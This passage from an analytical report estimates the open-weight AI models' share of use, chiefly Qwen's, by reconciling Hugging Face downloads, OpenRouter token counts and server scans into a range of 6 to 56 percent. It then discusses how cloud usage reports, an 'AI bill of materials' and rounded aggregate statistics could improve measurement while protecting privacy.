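Qwen's share is limited because DeepSeek and Xiaomi together leave only 14.4 points of the Chinese share for everyone else. The two makers with the most downloads have the fewest tokens. The rank correlation between downloads and tokens is −0.6, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Four makers are far too few for a general conclusion, and Meta and Xiaomi are in the table because they are known exceptions. But the result shows that a strong overall correlation can't be relied on for individual makers.

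Cumulative counts also include old downloads, which could explain Meta's position but not Qwen's. In December 2025, Qwen's models were downloaded 87.5 million times, compared with 61.3 million for eight other leading makers combined. Qwen therefore had 59 percent of all nine makers' downloads just before it had at most 14.4 percent of the tokens.

Size explains part of the mismatch. People download Qwen's small models to run on their own machines, while OpenRouter's customers mostly want large models that they can't run themselves. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has 47 percent of lifetime downloads, which is much closer to its 31 percent share of tokens than its small share of all downloads is. Even among these large models, MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, has many tokens but few downloads. A few hosting companies may have each downloaded it once and served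 everybody else. A low launch price could also have attracted heavy users who soon moved on.

Meta's zero means only that no Llama model made OpenRouter's top ten, not that people stopped using Llama. The server scans found several Llama models widely installed during the same months, which supports Longpre and colleagues' view that OpenRouter's sample is narrow. But the scans don't show that downloads are a good measure of use, because an old model can remain installed without being used.

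Downloads therefore indicate reasonably well which region's models people obtain, and fairly well which small models they run locally. For large models, hosted token counts are better evidence of use. Neither measure covers deployments like Airbnb's.

### Combining the sources into a range

An analyst can combine these sources in five steps:

1. Define the quantity, the group of models and the period.
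2. Divide use into channels that overlap as little as possible, such as hosted services and machines that users control.
3. For each channel, find the lowest and highest share that the evidence supports, and widen the range to allow for people the source leaves out.
4. Estimate how much of all use goes through each channel, again as a range.
5. Calculate the lowest and highest totals, and publish them with every assumption.

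The calculation is a weighted average:

S = w · h + (1 − w) · p

Here *S* is the family's share of all work that open-weight language models do, *h* is its share on hosted services, *p* is its share on machines that users control, and *w* is the proportion of all such work that hosted services handle.

For Qwen in early 2026, the sources give these values:

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
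| *h*, Qwen's share on hosted services | 0% | 29% | the 14.4 points left on OpenRouter, doubled because Alibaba's own cloud also serves Qwen |
| *p*, Qwen's share on users' machines | 21% | 68% | the year-long server scan for the low value, February 2026 downloads for the high one |
| *w*, the proportion of work on hosted services | 30% | 70% | an assumption |

The 68 percent comes from Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February, compared with 71.2 million for eight other makers combined. It is probably too high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month and the comparison leaves out some makers, such as Google.

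The lowest total, 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 21 = 6 percent, combines the low shares with a large hosted sector. The highest, 0.3 × 29 + 0.7 × 68 = 56 percent, combines the high shares with a small hosted sector. Qwen's share of the work could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 56 percent. That range is too wide to report as a headline figure, but it rules out treating Qwen's 68 percent of downloads as its share of use.

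The midpoint of 31 percent isn't a best estimate, because nothing shows that the true value is near the middle. Finding out which unknown affects the range most is more useful. If the analyst knew that *p* was 45 percent, the range would shrink to between 14 and 40 percent. Knowing that *w* was 50 percent would leave it at 11 to 49 percent. Better data on private deployment would therefore narrow the range more than better data on the size of the hosted sector.

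Some evidence doesn't fit into the formula. For example, Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks can't be turned into a share without a total to divide them by. Such cases are best listed beside the range as proof that large private deployments exist.

### What closer access would reveal

Hugging Face could publish estimates of distinct users by model and region from its existing logs. That would remove most repeat requests from public counts and show which organisations' servers fetch a model. It still wouldn't show what happened after the download, so a retailer that used the model to serve a million customers would count as one user.

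Reports from cloud companies would fill more of the gap. These companies already record use of the models in their own catalogues to bill for it, so they could publish monthly tokens by model at little extra cost. Ten hosting companies account for 47 percent of the observations in Xu and colleagues' scan, so reports from a few companies could cover a large part of the market. But when a customer rents a bare machine and installs a model, the cloud company would have to look inside the machine to identify the model. Many customers would object, because businesses rent machines partly to keep their data and methods private.

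The House committee chairs' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This list would have revealed the base of Composer 2 without monitoring users. But competitors could use it to learn how a company built its product, and attackers could use it to learn which known weaknesses to try. A list for products on sale wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

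Download logs are sensitive even if they omit the content of anyone's requests. They could show that a law firm was testing a Chinese model, or that a particular researcher had downloaded a model altered to remove its safeguards. Investigators or employers could demand the logs, and thieves could steal them. Hugging Face limits this risk by leaving file names out of the download reports it gives organisations.

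Publishing only totals would protect most people's privacy. A cloud company could report how many customers used each model in a month, rounded to the nearest 50, and leave out any model with fewer than 50 customers. If 4,000 customers used Qwen, the rounded figure would be nearly as useful as the exact count. A hospital that was one of three customers for a rare medical model would stay hidden, but so would three criminals sharing a model altered to help with cyberattacks. A security agency that wanted to find them would need a legal route to the detailed records.
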